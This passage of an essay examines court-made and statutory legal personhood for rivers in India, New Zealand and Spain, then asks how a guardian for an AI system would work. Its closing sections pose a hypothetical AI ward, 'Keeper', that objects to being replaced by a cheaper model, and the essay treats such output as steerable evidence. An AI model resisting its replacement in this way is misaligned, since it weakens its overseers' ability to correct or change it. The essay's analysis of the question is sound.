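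Only the state had lawyers in court that day. The record lists one other participant, a "caveator-in-person", meaning someone who had asked to be heard before the judges made any order and planned to speak without a lawyer, but that person was absent. The Advocate General had a duty to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings, but his client was the government that wanted their status suspended. Lord Shaw had wanted a next friend for the Mullicks' idol, but the Ganga had none. A next friend probably would not have changed the result, because courts often grant stays at a first hearing, but could have asked the judges to suspend the rivers' liabilities and not their rights.

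The order names only the judgment of March 20, not *Miglani*, in which the judges had declared "rivers" in general to be persons. Read literally, this might mean that the Ganga was still a person inside Uttarakhand under *Miglani* while the March 20 judgment was on hold, though a judge would probably hesitate to recognize a status that the Supreme Court had suspended in the other case.

In November 2017 the state had two petitions pending, one against the December 2016 orders and one against the ruling on personhood, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2017). Another petitioner, Mahmuda, was also challenging both, months after the deadline. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the appeal. In July 2026, nine years after the two-sentence order, two judges in Madras still described the Uttarakhand ruling as stayed.

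### Guardians who work for the polluter

The choice of guardians drew the most convincing criticism. Natural Justice argued that the ruling left the rivers with people who had already failed to protect them. The High Court's own ruling supports this, because it named the Chief Secretary of Uttarakhand a guardian only ten paragraphs after ordering the same official to start cooperating and warning that the central government would otherwise proceed alone.

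The state's conduct afterwards supports the critics. It had gone to the Supreme Court over the mining ban before it challenged the rivers' personhood, and Dialogue Earth reports that the Court stayed the ban in May 2017. The ban had none of personhood's legal oddities, since it raised no question about suing a river and two local magistrates were answerable for carrying it out. The government therefore opposed a plain order that would have protected the riverbed, as well as the untidy legal theory of personhood.

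The guardians had no budget and few defined duties. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) cites an estimate that towns along the Ganga discharge more than 3,000 million liters of untreated sewage into it every day. No official could have stopped that within a year without money for treatment plants. The judges set no targets for reducing it, and a duty to promote a river's "well being" is too vague to show that an official has broken it. Days before the ruling, New Zealand's parliament had passed a law making the Whanganui River a legal person, and it provided money and a detailed structure. A court deciding a petition about encroachment could not easily have done the same, but it could have set deadlines for sewage, as it did for everything else.

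Narain also found it worrying that the judges based the rivers' protection on Hindu belief when Hindu nationalism was growing. Critics cited by Natural Justice asked why a polluted river that nobody worships should get less protection. Krishna defended the ruling but disliked its reliance on Hindu belief. He wrote that people had revered the Ganga since before the word "Hindu" existed, and that Mohammad Salim's petition showed that reverence for it crossed religious lines.

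Defenders argue that personhood makes people take notice. Mishra liked the ruling because it matched the traditional idea of the river as a mother, but he said it would be only words on paper unless somebody implemented it. The defenders are partly right about attention. Few people outside Uttarakhand would have heard of a missing management board, and lawyers were still discussing this ruling nine years later. But the attention went mostly to whether a river can be a person, and much less to the board, the occupiers and the mining that Salim's case was about.

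### Animals, a lake and Mother Nature

Courts continued to use the same reasoning after the stay. In 2018 the High Court of Uttarakhand declared the entire animal kingdom a legal entity with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. According to SCC Online, a legal news service, the court placed every citizen of the state in loco parentis (in the place of a parent). Sunder Raj lists two similar decisions, one on animals in Haryana in 2019 and one on Sukhna Lake in Chandigarh in 2020, in which citizens again became the guardians. Justice Rajiv Sharma, who wrote the Ganga ruling, also sat in these cases, so they reflect one judge's efforts more than a trend among Indian judges. In 2022 a judge of the Madras High Court applied the same wording about a living person's rights, duties and liabilities to "Mother Nature".

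Making every citizen a guardian solves the problem of the official who works for the polluter, since some citizens will usually be independent. But no particular citizen has to act, so nobody is at fault when a lake silts up. Justice Pal's worry about meddling volunteers also applies more strongly when there are millions of them.

Sunder Raj thinks these judges made a basic mistake in giving natural things duties. In his view, a river or animal should have only rights, because duties and liabilities allow people to sue it. He reports that the Supreme Court ruled out the whole approach in 2023, when it refused to extend legal personality to non-human entities in a case brought by the People's Charioteer Organization.

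### One right and no duties

In July 2026 the Madras High Court found a way to recognize a river that avoids most of Uttarakhand's objections. The case, *Sivanupandian v. District Collector*, began, like Salim's, with an encroachment. Sivanupandian controlled a 400-year-old pillared hall beside a bathing place on the Tamirabarani River in Tamil Nadu. Somebody had put up walls in the hall, and visitors had to pay a fee to use the bathing place. Justices G. R. Swaminathan and B. Pugalendhi upheld his eviction and handed the hall to a nearby temple for restoration.

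It emerged during the hearings that mourners who performed funeral rites at the Tamirabarani River threw in the clothes, slippers and other belongings of the dead. Volunteers had collected between 86 and 90 tonnes of clothes in three weeks of May. The cloth traps and suffocates turtles in the river, which provides drinking water for millions of people. Statutes already banned this kind of pollution but had not stopped it, and some Hindus defended the practice as religious freedom.

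The judges answered the mourners in religious terms. Hindus worship the Tamirabarani as a goddess, and a deity is a legal person. When the judges asked the objectors whether they could desecrate their own goddess, they had no reply. Knowing about the stay, the judges insisted that the river was a person because she was a deity, not because she was a river. They gave her only the right not to be polluted and added that "no other right or duty or liability" followed, so nobody can sue the Tamirabarani over floods or anything else.

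The distinction between a deity and a river is weaker than the Madras judges suggested, since the Uttarakhand judges had also relied on worship and on the idol cases. The difference that matters is how much personhood each court granted. The Madras judges quoted the Ayodhya judgment on limiting personhood to its purpose, and they followed that rule even when deciding specific practices. Mourners may still immerse ashes, for example, but only in unfired clay pots, which dissolve. Babulkar's question about bathers needed an answer this specific.

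The judges did not appoint a guardian. They ordered the district administration to keep the river clean, the local council to impose fines, and the police to help volunteers who stop people from dumping, and they are keeping the case open to check on progress. Dumping is now also contempt of court. All of this could work without the river being a person, because it rests on the court's power to give orders to officials and the public. The judges seem to have known this. They wrote that law alone would not be enough and that people had to change, and they recalled a preacher who persuaded people to stop hunting turtles by comparing the turtles to daughters coming home to give birth. Subramaniam and Singhal defend the ruling on the same ground in *A river became a deity and a person between two hearings*. They think the judges used personhood both to forbid dumping and to change how people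 see it. Weighing the clothes again next May could show whether it has worked.

This solution works only for rivers that Hindus worship. The judges said it took nothing away from people of other religions, because it gave no one a claim to land. That meets the Ayodhya judges' concern about land.

### Nine years later

The Ganga and Yamuna have not become noticeably healthier. Choudhury reports in *Poor health of Yamuna reflects everything wrong with civic administration* that a Supreme Court bench wrote in November 2026 that, despite huge spending, "pollution in the Yamuna has only increased". The river receives wastewater from 520 drains. Because the personhood ruling was in force for less than four months, this is not evidence that personhood failed, but nobody can cite a cleaner river as evidence that it worked.

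The 2026 bench issued its orders without relying on the river being a person. It ordered every sewage plant to install tamper-proof meters and sensors within a month and to publish live readings, and said it would treat any gap in the readings of more than 24 hours as proof that the plant was not running. A public website must name the officer responsible for each plant and each major drain, and these officers must file sworn reports with the Court every month. If the water gets worse while it flows through a state, that state is accountable. This handles the problem of borders more practically than putting one state's Chief Secretary in charge of the whole river. The orders also give named people duties specific enough for a judge to tell when someone has broken them. The three guardians of 2017 never had such duties.

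Specific orders can still go unfulfilled. In July 2026 the Supreme Court gave the government of Bihar six weeks to clear illegal structures from a stretch of the Ganga's bank in Patna (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Bihar Govt To Clear Encroachments Along Banks Of Ganga*). In October it allowed another twelve weeks (Chacko, 2026, *Daily Court Digest*). Almost ten years earlier, the High Court of Uttarakhand had given officials twelve weeks to remove two occupiers at Haridwar.

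## How do river guardians work under New Zealand's statute?

The Whanganui River has two guardians, who together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua. The river's tribes nominate one and the government nominates the other. They act for the river, a legal person that owns part of its bed and a NZ$30 million fund, but not its water. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* sets out these arrangements. It received royal assent on March 20, 2017, the same day the Uttarakhand judges ruled on the Ganga and Yamuna.

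### A dispute over who owned a river

The Whanganui flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. Māori tribes (iwi) and subtribes (hapū) have long lived along the river and fished it for eels and lampreys. In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori their lands and fisheries.

In the Act, the Crown lists what it did afterwards. From the mid-1880s it removed fishing weirs so that steamboats could pass, and some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted of crimes. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later, without consulting the tribes, the government set up the Tongariro Power Scheme, which diverts the river's headwaters to generate electricity.

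Between 1938 and 1962 the tribes pursued a claim through a series of courts and a royal commission. English law required them to claim title to the riverbed, although they regarded the river as one indivisible thing. They won several findings but did not get the river. The Crown and Whanganui Iwi, the main tribal group, signed a deed of settlement on August 5, 2014, according to *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a page by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty claims.

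The Act carries out that deed. The tribes gave up their historical claims over the river for good, and the Crown apologized and recognized the river as a living whole. Personhood probably suited both sides because neither had to accept that the other owned the river. In a law article on the Whanganui and Te Urewera, a former national park that is also a legal person, Reynecke describes personhood as a compromise and asks whether it is "purely symbolic".

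### The whole bundle, with exceptions

Under section 14, the river, named Te Awa Tupua, has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The Uttarakhand judges wrote "living person". The New Zealand wording is safer because legal personhood doesn't imply a right to life. Companies, for example, are legal persons without that right.

Section 16 then removes much of what section 14 seems to give. Unless the Act expressly provides otherwise, it does not limit existing private property rights in the river, affect anyone's rights to water, fish or plants, or change how other laws apply. In Kurki's terms, Parliament gave the river the whole bundle, then took back the contentious items. In 2026, the Madras judges instead gave the Tamirabarani only one right.

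The Act also sets the legal person's physical boundaries. Like the Uttarakhand ruling, it covers tributaries that flow only part of the time, and it adds connected lakes and wetlands. But the Act treats them all as one person, and a survey map marks the edge of the catchment.

Personhood works mainly through officials who make decisions under other laws. When a decision under one of the laws the statute lists affects the river, the official must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and four values called Tupua te Kawa. One of these is the tribes' saying "I am the River and the River is me". Under other laws, the official need only have "particular regard" to the status and values. Any written decision must explain how the official complied. Parliament has kept adding to the list, most recently through a fast-track approvals law in 2024 and a water services law in 2025. Officials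 keep their discretion, so one who takes the values seriously and still approves a project has probably obeyed the law.

### The two guardians

Before nominating a guardian, the Crown and the tribes must each tell the other the name and invite comments. They then appoint both guardians jointly for three years, and can remove one only if they agree. The government therefore cannot dismiss the tribes' nominee on its own. In Uttarakhand, by contrast, all three guardians were officials. The Crown still nominates one of the guardians, though, and the Act has no tie-break for when the two guardians disagree.

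The guardians speak for the river, look after its land, run its fund and decide who can use its name. They must act in the river's interests and can take part in any official process that affects it. Three advisers support them but cannot make decisions for them. The guardians must publish an annual report with audited accounts, and a minister must present it to Parliament. By contrast, a shebait's accounts usually become public only when somebody sues him.

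Guardians who act in good faith, within the office's functions, are not personally liable for their mistakes. A guardian who gambled away the river's fund, as the invented shebait Haridas did with his temple's, would not be protected. A harder case is an honest guardian who loses the river a good claim by forgetting a deadline. The protection seems to cover that too, and the river would bear the loss.

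Only Te Pou Tupua can sue in the river's name, because the Act requires it to exercise the river's rights and does not provide for a next friend. But the Act gives Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, the right to make submissions and speak for itself at any hearing about the river. This right is close to what Justice Pal wanted for Hindu worshippers.

A dispute over bottled water shows that a group can argue from the river's values without being the river's guardian. In 2018 an applicant asked Horizons Regional Council for permission to take groundwater for bottling. Of the 37 submissions, 33 were against. According to the NZ Herald, the independent commissioners found that the bore would have no direct physical effect on the river, because the deep aquifer was unlikely to be connected to it. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that the subtribe Ngāti Patutokotoko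 appealed to the Environment Court. It challenged the finding that the bore was consistent with the river's values, Tupua te Kawa, and complained that the applicant had not notified it.

Spain made the opposite choice in 2022, when its parliament gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon in Murcia. Under Law 19/2022, any person may go to court in the lagoon's name and can recover legal costs if they win. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in November 2024. The lagoon also has official representatives, but others can sue without waiting for them to notice a problem. The drawback is that anyone can also bring a bad case in the lagoon's name and lose it, which is the problem Pal saw with volunteers.

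### What the river owns

| | Does the river own it? |
| --- | --- |
| Parts of the bed that the Crown owned in 2017 | Yes, including most of the gravel and sand |
| Parts of the bed with private owners | Only if the owner and the guardians agree to a transfer |
| Parts of the bed that are Māori freehold land | Only if the Māori Land Court orders it, with the consent of owners holding at least 75 percent |
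| Dams, bridges and other structures | No |
| Water, fish and wildlife | No |

The river does not have full control even over its own part of the bed. Land that was a conservation area, national park or reserve keeps that status, and the conservation authorities still manage it. The guardians can lease the bed for less than 35 years, but they cannot sell or mortgage it, even in an emergency, when a shebait could raise money on the land.

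The biggest gap is the lack of any right to the water. Nobody needs the guardians' consent to take, dam or divert it. At most, the council deciding on a new permit can treat them as an affected party. The Act also preserves existing permits. In the Act, the Crown acknowledged that the tribes see the Tongariro diversion as contrary to their customs and that it "remains a significant grievance", but the Act does not stop the diversion. Genesis Energy, which runs the power scheme, has a seat on the group that writes the river's strategy.

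The deed of settlement, not the Act, sets the Crown's contribution to the fund, Te Korotete, at NZ$30 million. The river holds the fund and the guardians administer it. They must award the Crown's money as competitive grants but can use the income more freely, including to cover their own costs. If the NZ$30 million stayed intact and earned four percent a year, the annual income would be NZ$1.2 million.

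For tax purposes the river and Te Pou Tupua count as one person, and the office's income is exempt. But if the guardians spend NZ$50,000 on something outside the Act's purposes, the law treats the office as having received NZ$50,000 of taxable income. The river also pays no local property taxes on its bed. New Zealand's Parliament settled the income tax question in two statutory sections, whereas in India judges had to settle it for deities in court.

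### Uttarakhand's objections

Uttarakhand's government had complained that nobody knew who the rivers' custodians were or who would pay when people were harmed. The Act deals with the first complaint by setting out who appoints the guardians, how long they serve and what happens when one leaves. It also answers the Advocate General's question about bathers by preserving existing public use of the river and expressly allowing members of Whanganui Iwi to bathe and hold baptisms in it.

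The Act did not have to resolve the objection about borders, because the Whanganui lies entirely within New Zealand, which has no states, and Parliament could bind all four councils along the river. A similar statute passed by one Indian state would still have no force in the next state downstream.

OsloMet's *The Ganges and Yamuna Rivers* reports that the Indian state was worried about claims from the families of people who drown. In New Zealand, the river owns the former Crown land but is not liable, as its owner, for public access or navigation. A national no-fault scheme also compensates people for accidental injury and death and bars most lawsuits over them. A drowned kayaker's family would therefore claim from the scheme, whatever the river's legal status.

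Liability for property damage is less clear. If a dam that existed in 2017 releases water and floods a shop, its operator cannot shift the blame to the river, because the Act excludes the river's liability as landowner for existing structures and authorized activities. But if gravel builds up on the river's own bed, the guardians ignore it, and the next flood is worse as a result, a shopkeeper might sue the river as landowner. She might not win, but suppose she is awarded NZ$1,000,000 and the guardians have NZ$200,000 they are free to spend.

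The guardians cannot sell or mortgage the bed to find the other NZ$800,000, and they have to give away the Crown's contribution as grants. The Act requires them to notify the trust and two government ministers and to discuss the unpaid claim with them. The trust and the ministers may agree to help, but nobody is obliged to pay. The shopkeeper might try to collect from the fund, which the Act does not expressly protect from creditors, but a judge could reasonably say that Parliament meant the money for the river. She is still better off than the shopkeeper at Haridwar, whose river owned nothing.

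### What has happened since 2017

Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia were the first guardians. Turia stepped down in 2021, and Keria Ponga replaced her that October, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021). Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed* gives their term as three years. Parliament changed the Act in 2022 so that guardians whose terms expire stay in office until they are reappointed or replaced, which keeps the river represented in the meantime.

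Since 2024, writers on the river have reported more about other bodies than about the two guardians. *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) studies the 17-member strategy group Te Kōpuka and the rebuilding of the port at the river's mouth. The research drew on more than 30 interviews from late 2022 and early 2023 and had support from the tribal trust.

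At the port, a collective of subtribes oversees how the project applies the Act, and staff and contractors attend training on the river's values. The project's framework aims to restore abundance in the river, whereas ordinary planning law aims to avoid or limit damage. The collaboration also had practical uses. Horizons Regional Council's *Further information* credits a tribal body, Te Rūnanga o Tūpoho, with identifying roughly where whale bones lay buried at one of the harbor works.

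Te Kōpuka has been slower. The Act required it to publish a draft strategy within 18 months of the settlement date, by November 2018. In April 2024 Cribb and colleagues reported that the first draft was in its first round of public consultation. Once the strategy is final, councils have to consider their plans in light of it, but they can decide not to change them.

Cribb and colleagues conclude that the Whanganui is an example of Indigenous law more than of rights for nature, because in practice people work from the tribes' values and pay less attention to personhood. Both of their cases were about collaborative bodies, so they were unlikely to find that the guardians had a central role. Even so, their conclusion is a useful warning to anyone who wants to copy only the personhood, for AI systems or anything else.

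The largest restoration project, Mouri Tūroa, also ran through the trust. The four-year effort to reduce soil erosion and improve water quality started in 2022 with NZ$7.85 million from a government jobs program, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. The Department of Conservation's *Mouri Tūroa* (2025) lists jobs and training for the tribes' descendants among its aims. The project was due to finish in September 2025, and the Chronicle reported that continuing the work would require more funding.

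*The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026) argues that the Act leaves real power with the state and lets the river be a legal subject only through "human proxies". The first criticism is strong on water, because the tribes gained a voice in decisions about it but no veto. The second applies to every legal person that cannot speak, whoever appoints its guardian. Simon proposes basing government itself on Māori authority and knowledge, which goes well beyond redesigning Te Pou Tupua.

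### A mountain with eight representatives

In January 2025 Parliament used the model again for Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island. The Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025 made the mountain and its neighboring peaks a legal person called Te Kāhui Tupua. An eight-member group called Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi represents it. The eight tribes of Taranaki choose four members and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointments to Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi* (2025) records the minister's choices on April 7, 2025: Bruce Clarkson, Stephen Daysh, Rex Hendry and Hemi Sundgren, who serve until March 31, 2028.

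The split between tribes and Crown is equal, as on the Whanganui, but a larger group can bring in more kinds of expertise and keep working when one member resigns. As on the river, the tribes also have their own organization, Te Tōpuni Ngārahu. Tukaki (2026), in *EIGHT IWI, ONE KAUPAPA*, reports that the organization now wants to strengthen Māori leadership across the region as well as look after the mountain.

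## What would a guardian for an AI system do, and does the comparison hold?

A guardian for an AI system would hold money for it, sign contracts and go to court in its name, and account to a judge for the spending. The rules for Hindu deities suit those tasks if the AI system serves a purpose that people have chosen, such as keeping a town's records. They work badly for protecting an AI system for its own sake, because nobody could reliably tell what was good for it, and the company that owned it could rewrite it.

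### Ward or trustee?

Proposals about AI personhood often confuse two opposite arrangements. A Hindu deity is a ward, a person for whom a guardian, in this case the shebait, makes the decisions. In other proposals, the AI system makes the decisions and humans supervise or pay.

An early version of this second idea came from the American law professor Solum (1992), who asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether an AI system could be a trustee, managing property for somebody else's benefit. He imagined the change happening gradually. At first a program invests the trust's money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee reviews its work and makes the final decisions. Then people who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow the program's investment advice, because trusts in which humans overrule it do worse. One human trustee can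 now look after tens of thousands of trusts, mostly by signing papers. Finally somebody sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

American trust law already accepted companies and governments as trustees, and in principle even infants, though a Virginia court had removed an infant trustee in 1916, so Solum did not think a program was disqualified just because it was not human. He asked whether the program could do the job, and took an easy case, a trust that held only publicly traded shares and left the trustee almost no discretion. Even there, the program might have to hire a private detective if a beneficiary's checks kept coming back unopened. He considered the objections that an AI system could not compensate the beneficiaries for its mistakes, and that some decisions might need judgment it lacked. The second objection has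 weakened since 1992. Luna, the AI agent that runs the San Francisco shop, makes many decisions that need judgment, though not always well.

Luna is roughly halfway along Solum's path, because it makes most of the decisions and Andon Labs can overrule it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes formalizing a similar arrangement, in which a European limited company would be the legal person, an AI system would direct its operations, and humans would keep the formal liability. The Delaware draft bill is similar. Albania's government claimed in 2025 to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, according to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. The government presented the appointment as a measure against corruption, which is close to Solum's reason for dropping the human trustee.

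| | Hindu deity | AI system as ward | AI system as trustee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the decisions | The shebait | A human guardian | The AI system |
| Who should benefit | The worshippers | The AI system, or the people it serves | The beneficiaries |
| Main risk | The shebait steals or neglects the worship | The guardian steals or neglects the AI system | The AI system makes mistakes and cannot pay for them |

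The word "agent" adds to the confusion. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and usually takes instructions from that person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in this sense under the common law. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the technical definition requires an AI agent to plan and act independently, but does not require it to be a person or to have legal authority. Guardianship would not give an AI system the authority to act for others. A guardian acts for a ward who cannot give instructions, so making an AI system a ward would authorize a human to act for it.

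The two arrangements also require the human to be loyal to different parties, so one person could not honestly do both jobs. Suppose an AI system manages a $500,000 trust for a girl called Nina and loses $100,000 on bad investments, and Nina's mother asks a court to replace it with a bank. A human supervising the system for Nina's sake should support the request, but the system's guardian might have to oppose it, because the company that runs the system may shut it down once it loses the job.

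### A patent for DABUS

The most direct use of Indian deity law for AI concerns patents. Stephen Thaler filed patent applications for a food container and a device for attracting attention, naming DABUS, an AI system he built, as the inventor. The European Patent Office, Britain's highest court and a federal court in Australia all refused. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. India's patent office objected that DABUS was not a person, and the application was still pending in March 2024.

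Ganguli (2024) argues in *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'* that Indian law could accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor. The Indian Patents Act lets any person who claims to be the "true and first inventor" apply for a patent. It does not require that person to be human, and it defines "person" only as including the government. Ganguli concludes from the Ayodhya judges' reasoning about idols and ships that a court could also make an autonomous AI system a legal person, and that the system could then be both inventor and applicant, alone or with a human.

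The Ayodhya judges might not have agreed, since they refused to make Ram's birthplace a person partly because ordinary law could already protect the worshippers. Thaler had an ordinary remedy too, so by their test DABUS looks more like the birthplace than the deity. The UK Supreme Court observed that he might have succeeded if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. A German court was willing to let him name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, though another German decision rejected that wording.

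Ganguli recognizes that personhood would raise questions of privacy, security and liability, but does not propose a guardian. DABUS would need one to pay the renewal fees on its patent, license the food container and sue anyone who copied it. The obvious choice is Thaler, who would then control both the patent and its owner, and nobody would be in a position to complain if he kept the license fees. A shebait has to spend a deity's income on its worship. DABUS needs electricity, but it is hard to say what else Thaler would have to spend its income on.

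### The ship and the elder

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by four Google DeepMind researchers, treats personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does, but puts more weight on how freely a society can take it apart and reassemble it for a particular problem. An AI system might be open to sanctions, for example, without having a vote. This approach would leave aside the question of whether DABUS is really a person.

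Two of their examples produce very different bundles of duties. For the ownerless agent, which they compare to a ship, the important duties are those it owes to people, while in the case of the Whanganui River, people owe duties to the river. The researchers also imagine a "digital elder", an AI system that has kept a community's history and language for generations, taught its children and advised its leaders. They ask whether people might come to see it as an ancestor and feel bound to care for it, as Whanganui Māori do with their river.

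The elder is the better candidate for a guardian, but AI systems are a long way from having such a guardian. The tribes' relationship with the river took centuries to form, while companies often retire an AI model within a few years of releasing it.

The researchers doubt that requiring every AI system to have a human owner or guardian would be enough. A guardian can die or disappear, leaving what they call an "orphan" AI. The Supreme Court of India said a court could appoint a manager for the Sikh scripture that had none, and a court could likewise appoint a new guardian for an AI system. But without the passwords, the new guardian could not find out where the system was running, whereas a new manager of land can walk onto it.

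Another proposal starts from what an AI system might want. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* discusses work by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who suggested that offering financial incentives to AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude might help with safety. In a pilot, they donated money to a charity that Claude had "chosen". Such an offer works only if the humans keep their promise, and an AI system with its own assets would not have to rely on them as much.

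Enforcing such a promise is perhaps the clearest job for a guardian of an AI system's own interests. Suppose a company promises $2,000 to a charity if an AI system reports a flaw in its own training, and it does. A guardian could sue if the company failed to pay, and a judge could check whether the charity had received the money without having to decide whether the AI system had feelings. The guardian would have to be independent of the company, for the same reason that Lord Shaw wanted a next friend with no stake in the Mullick brothers' quarrel.

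### What the guardian would need

Suppose the people of a fishing town have relied on an AI system called Keeper for twenty years to record the town's history and teach it to their children. They raise $2 million to maintain Keeper, and the legislature makes it a legal person with a guardian named Ruth.

Ruth first needs a purpose that a judge can use to assess her work. "Keeping the town's history and teaching it to the town's children" would do, because a judge could check whether the records were intact and whether lessons had taken place. A duty to promote Keeper's "well-being" would be as hard to enforce as the same duty toward the Ganga.

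The town council could nominate Ruth as guardian, and a court could confirm the choice. The company that supplies the underlying model should not appoint her, since she may have to sue it, and Uttarakhand showed the problem with a guardian who works for the likely defendant. Two guardians, as on the Whanganui, would need a way to break ties, because Keeper would need quick decisions if a server failed.

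Managing the money is the easy part of Ruth's job. If the $2 million earns four percent, she has $80,000 a year. She might spend $50,000 on computing and $20,000 on her own fee and an annual audit, which leaves $10,000 for emergencies.

Access to the system is a harder problem, and one that shebaits never faced because they could see when the roof leaked. Ruth would not know that the company had changed the model overnight unless it told her. She would need advance notice of updates, a log of past changes, and a copy of the software and records that she could run elsewhere if the company failed. If the company objects that this would expose its trade secrets, it could deposit the copy with an independent custodian, who would release it only in specified circumstances such as bankruptcy.

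Finally, a court must be able to remove Ruth, and someone must have the right to ask it to. Any resident of the town could have that right, as a deity's worshippers do. Ruth should also publish accounts every year, as the river's guardians do, because a resident cannot complain about spending that nobody has disclosed.

### When the ward disagrees

Lord Shaw could treat the shebait as the voice of the idol's will because an idol never contradicts its shebait. But suppose Ruth decides to move Keeper to a cheaper model, and Keeper produces a message objecting to the move. A resident who also opposes the move could take that message to court.

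Guardians already deal with wards who have opinions, such as older children and adults with cognitive disabilities. A judge could consider Keeper's objection in the same way. But a company trains an AI system to answer in certain ways, and the wording of a question can change the answer. The resident might have got the objection by asking, "Wouldn't it be terrible if Ruth replaced you?" Ruth could get the opposite answer just as easily. If judges wanted to use such statements, they would have to ask the questions themselves, neutrally and more than once, and treat the answers as evidence, not instructions.

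In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard go further and doubt that a guardian's duty to "listen" to an AI system makes sense. Under their account, the AI system would remain an object in law, as the physical river does. The law does not regard objects as capable of speech, so ordering a company's officers to listen to one or comply with its requests would be incoherent.

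This seems too strong. The law can require people to pay attention to things that do not speak. A ship's officer must watch the radar, but that duty does not make the radar a legal speaker. Solum similarly suggested that if the person who sets up a trust requires the trustee to follow a program's investment advice, the law might treat the program as part of the terms of the trust. The trustee would then be obeying the person who wrote the terms. Keeper's statute could likewise require Ruth to record Keeper's output on any major decision and give reasons for departing from it, without treating Keeper as a speaker.

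The objection is stronger if the output is supposed to reveal what Keeper wants. The officer can check the ships on his radar screen by looking out of the window, but Ruth has no independent way to check a message about Keeper's wishes.

The opposite risk is that Ruth finds Keeper's advice usually better than her own judgment and starts to approve whatever it suggests, like Solum's human trustee who mostly signs papers. Keeper would then be running its own estate through her. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice", and it prefers narrower arrangements. In its example, Brad lets an AI system, Amer, decide on the expenses of raising a child, Christopher, until he is an adult. Amer has a defined job that ends on a known date, and the money is for Christopher. Ruth's guardianship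 has no end date, so the court would have to check periodically that she was still making the decisions.

### Which thing is the ward?

A company can run many copies of an AI system at once and change them all with one update, which no one can do with a river or an idol.

A statute could decide which copies of an AI system belong to the legal person by following the ruling on the Sikh scripture, which made personhood depend on a copy's role in a gurdwara. The copy that serves the town under Ruth's supervision would be part of the legal person, but a backup, or the same model answering questions for a bank, would not.

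*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would attach legal personhood to a registered title. An AI agent would need a certificate to operate in the economy, and a record of which system had created which would make it harder for a badly behaved agent to copy itself and start again under a clean name. For an agent that trades with strangers, a register works better than a role because strangers can't recognize its status from a physical setting such as a gurdwara.

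When an AI system changes, its guardian can look to the deity cases, which treat the purpose as the legal person. The Calcutta judges therefore let the endowment for Shiva continue after the river washed the image away. Suppose the company retires Keeper's model. Ruth can move the town's records to the company's new model for the same $50,000 a year, although its answers will sound different. Or she can keep the old model running privately for $120,000, which comes to $140,000 a year with her fee and the audit. The fund's income is $80,000 a year, so it would run out in about 22 years. Ruth should switch, because the statute defines Keeper's purpose as preserving and teaching the town's history, and a replacement can serve that purpose just as the endowment could continue without the lost image.

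*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an online community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members say they have romantic relationships with AI companions. A companion's character depends on both the chat history and the particular model, so a new model given the same history can respond very differently. Retiring a model therefore feels like a death to some users, which gives the community a motive to campaign for companies to support old models indefinitely.

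If the legislature had made Keeper a legal person because Keeper itself might have interests, the residents would have a point that Indian law could not answer. The Calcutta judges could ignore the loss of the image because nobody thought the law protected the stone for its own sake. But replacing Keeper's model might destroy what such a law was meant to protect. The deity cases solve the problem of identity only when the AI system exists to serve a human purpose.

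The company's ownership of the AI system causes a related difficulty. Solum assumed that a company would own an AI trustee's hardware and software, and thought this no obstacle, because shareholders own companies that serve as trustees. Ownership matters more when the AI system is a ward, because an owner can normally sell, modify or destroy what he owns, while a guardian has to protect it. If the company can delete Keeper whenever it likes, Ruth can't protect it, even with $2 million. Lord Shaw dealt with the same conflict by denying the Mullicks any power to destroy their idol. A statute for AI systems would have to take a similar power away from the companies that build them, and they would resist more strongly than the Mullick family did.

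### Who would notice?

Most of the guardians who misbehaved in the Indian cases continued until somebody close to the temple objected, as Yasodanandan did in Kanpur. The Whanganui River also has people close to it, its tribes. Alexander, Simon and Pinard point out that the rights and duties in the river cases grew out of a long relationship between the custodians and the river, and that a new technology has no such tradition.

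People do become attached to machines, sometimes quickly. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named and promoted their Packbot robots, mourned their loss, and in some cases risked their lives to protect them, although they knew the robots could not suffer. Keeper's town would have plenty of residents willing to watch over Ruth.

Attachment is a less reliable sign of a good watcher for a commercial product than for a deity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* explains that developers choose how human their AI systems seem and often earn more when users become attached. Temple priests also profit from devotion, but they did not design the deity. A company accused of neglecting an AI system could find thousands of devoted customers to testify that it was treating the system well. It could also encourage them to demand personhood for a product it wanted to protect from regulators.

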